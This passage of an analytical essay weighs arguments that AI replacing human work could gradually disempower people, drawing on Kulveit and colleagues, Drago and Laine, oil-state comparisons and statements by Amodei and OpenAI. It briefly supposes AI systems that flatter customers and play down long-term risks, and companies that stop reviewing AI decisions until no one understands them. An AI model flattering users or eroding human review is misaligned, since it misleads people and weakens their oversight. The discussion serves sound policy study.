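| AI produces most of what people read and watch | Yes |
| AI companies use their wealth to influence governments | Yes, though workers would have more money and bargaining power to oppose them |

Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still hold office and sign bills, but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Experts can also defer to AI while keeping their jobs, like the radiologists who became less accurate when the AI was wrong. So keeping a person in every post wouldn't be enough to keep people in control.

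Full employment wouldn't be enough either, because people's bargaining power depends on how much others would lose if they stopped working. If the care company's employee went on strike, the company would lose at most 50 cents an hour, because that is the most the employee's time was worth once AI became cheap. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that whether advanced AI causes unemployment depends partly on whether people will accept any wage, but that in either case it is highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI.

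Drago and Laine, however, think that states would still have a reason to develop talent if only a small fraction of people remained economically useful. A state that needs one brilliant engineer for every thousand children can't tell at birth which child it will be, so it has to educate many of them. This incentive would protect schooling more than it would protect the bargaining power of the people the state turned out not to need.

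Drago and Laine quote OpenAI's definition of AGI and write that the vision of AGI is "human-substituting in its very definition". Their claim goes further than OpenAI's charter, because AI that outperformed people at *most* economically valuable work might still leave millions of workers whom governments could not do without. Susskind's stricter definition better fits the world these arguments describe.

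### People who don't work still vote

Children, pensioners and many disabled people do no paid work, but democracies don't treat them as worthless. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, relies on democracy to protect people in this way, since it expects them to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If most voters lost their incomes, they would presumably vote for somebody who promised to replace that money.

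British pensioners show that voters can defend their interests even when no employer needs their work. According to The Political Quarterly, the prospect of a tax on property wealth to pay for social care contributed to Theresa May losing her parliamentary majority in 2017.

But pensioners live among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that mistreated the old would anger people whose work it depends on. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone did work the country needed, so pensioners' success doesn't settle what would happen in such a democracy.

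Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Protests and strikes would do a government little harm, and it would lose less by taking rights away. AI surveillance could also help the government stop unrest before it started.

Making it easier for a government to ignore its voters wouldn't give it a reason to, though, and a government that did so could still lose the next election. Whether it then left office would depend on who enforced the result. Today, that is ultimately judges, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to serve a leader who has lost. If machines did their work, it would depend on whose instructions the machines followed. Elections are therefore a good protection as long as people, or AI systems that reliably obey the law, enforce the results.

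People could also lose their majority among voters if countries gave machines the vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and then outnumber people as both consumers and voters. A country could replace its workers with robots and still avoid this by not giving robots the vote.

### Norway and Oman

Norway is the obvious counterexample to the intelligence curse. It gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, yet it is a democracy with one of the highest standards of living in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press when it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

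This is better news than Drago and Laine suggest, because most of the leading AI companies are in countries that were democracies before AI arrived, just as Norway was a democracy before it found oil. It is much worse news for people in autocracies. Drago and Laine add that even established democracies can't take their institutions for granted, since freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

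Norway is only a partial test of the theory, however, because about 70 percent of its state revenue comes from other sources and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, courts and army. It shows that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from its people's work, but not that it could manage if it didn't need their work at all.

Oman is harder for the theory to explain because it wasn't a democracy. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also applies the oil analogy to AI, lists Oman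 among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog explain that rulers who fear a revolt buy support with public services. Drago and Laine answer that such rulers can always go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might remove their fear of revolt. If so, AI is more dangerous than oil mainly because the police and army can use it, and less because of the money it brings in. A government could then reduce the danger without protecting office jobs, for instance by keeping people in charge of armed force.

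### Living off capital

People who don't work can live off what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blogger's response to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their owners. Even if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. The blogger concludes that humanity as a whole would keep its economic power, but accepts that by default only a small fraction of people would own the capital, so economic power would become much more concentrated.

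In an earlier essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman proposed that governments tax capital instead of labour and use the money to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens".

Norway's oil fund shows roughly how much wealth this would take. It holds about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $300,000 for every Norwegian. If it paid out 4 percent a year, each would get $12,000, which isn't enough to live on in Norway. A fund that replaced most people's wages would have to be several times larger per person, and most countries have saved far less than Norway. If an economy grew by 10 to 20 percent a year, as Amodei thinks possible, its government could choose to build such a fund fairly quickly.

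Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would make people depend on the state when the state no longer depends on them. A government that pays everyone's income could threaten to cut payments to a region that votes against it. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away, which is a good reason to prefer Altman's version to a monthly payment. But ownership doesn't fully protect people. They can sell their shares in a bad year, and states have seized property before. Owners can also keep their property and still miss out on new wealth, as the English aristocracy mostly did with its land during the Industrial Revolution.

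Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxes AI to support its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't. Countries already tax companies at very different rates without the high-tax ones collapsing, so this worry seems stronger in an arms race than in ordinary trade. *Token Taxes* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That makes sense even if the incentive only weakens, because workers can push for such taxes more effectively while employers still need their labor.

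### AI that acts for its owner

For the next few years, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that complements people, partly because it would give voters time to organise. They call this a temporary fix. Once AI can do most work by itself, they want ordinary people to own AI systems that serve their users rather than the company that made them. This would depend heavily on price, because an AI worker that cost $20,000 a year could replace an employee, but few individuals could afford one. Drago later co-founded Workshop Labs to build models that serve their users. The company has joined Thinking Machines, according to *Luke Drago*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS.

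Personal AI might restore bargaining power even if it couldn't restore wages. A tenant with a good AI lawyer could challenge an eviction they can't afford to fight today. The landlord would have an AI lawyer too, perhaps running on a thousand times as much computing power. The extra power may not help much if the dispute depends on a few facts, but it could decide who wins a race to exploit a new market. Drago and Laine know of no general rule for whether greater intelligence brings increasing or diminishing returns.

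The blogger's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could ask an aligned AI, one that does what its owner wants and tells the truth, whether they were about to lose control. They would have every reason to act on the answer, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The blogger guesses that disempowerment of *everyone* despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Handing decisions to aligned AI might even increase people's control, because it could carry out their wishes more competently than they can.

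Kulveit and colleagues think that the combined effect of AI systems could leave people worse off even if each system obeys its instructions. For example, two competing shipping companies might use AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. If one owner stops reviewing the AI's decisions, that company can respond faster and win contracts, so the other owner has to do the same or lose business. Soon neither owner understands how their company works, although neither wanted that.

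Governments could stop such a race by requiring reviews from both companies. The blogger expects roughly this, but also describes how it might fail. With about 20 leading developers and hundreds of firms selling their models, customers might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, leaving a shrinking minority who want the truth.

The blogger gives good reasons to doubt that rulers and owners would lose control if their AI were honest. But those reasons offer little reassurance to everyone else, because billions of people would still be disempowered if a few thousand controlled the economy.

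### Whether people would resist

The blogger also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* and doubts that people would let the process run at all. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include many effects that speed up disempowerment but none that slow it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. People also react to what they expect, so the forecast itself could provoke a conflict that changes the outcome.

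Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice that they were losing control and stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law. Neither side of this argument can measure whether public resistance or corporate influence would be stronger. A slow process would give people plenty of time to understand the problem, but their ability to resist would probably shrink over that time, because a general strike works only while the economy needs the strikers.

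Research so far covers wages better than political power. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* draw on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. In one, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. In another, there are always some tasks AI can't do, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Neither simulation includes elections or armies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes a little further, with a flowchart in which capable AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to survive. The flowchart shows how these steps might connect but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

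Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's state revenue in 2022. If that share rose towards the 75 percent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. The sign would be ambiguous, because the share would also rise if a government successfully taxed AI companies to support its people. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence more directly, for example by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes.

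### What Amodei and OpenAI say about the danger

Amodei accepts much of this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. He thinks that if people lose that leverage, democracy's implicit social contract may stop working, and a small group could control government policy through its wealth.

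Amodei worries this is already starting. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of the American economy, which would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote in January 2026. He can imagine personal fortunes well into the trillions if powerful AI arrives. He also thinks that data centres now contribute so much to American growth that they tie the government's interests to those of the technology companies, and that this makes the companies reluctant to criticise the government.

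He wants companies to stay out of that bargain and governments to tax great wealth. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That is a good argument today, but it works only while politicians have to listen to the public. If ordinary people lost their leverage, as he fears they might, billionaires would have less reason to heed the warning.

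Altman and Pachocki say automating everything would be "dangerous", but they don't explain in detail why. They add that AI shouldn't become "untethered" from people's goals, and they reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and gains. They want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary.

The personal AGI and shared prosperity in their plan would help counter concentrated wealth, but they wouldn't make governments or companies need people. Deciding what is worth doing gives people power only if nothing can go ahead without their decision. For example, if an AI agent waits for a town council's approval before closing a school, the council stays in charge as long as councillors can understand the proposal well enough to refuse it.
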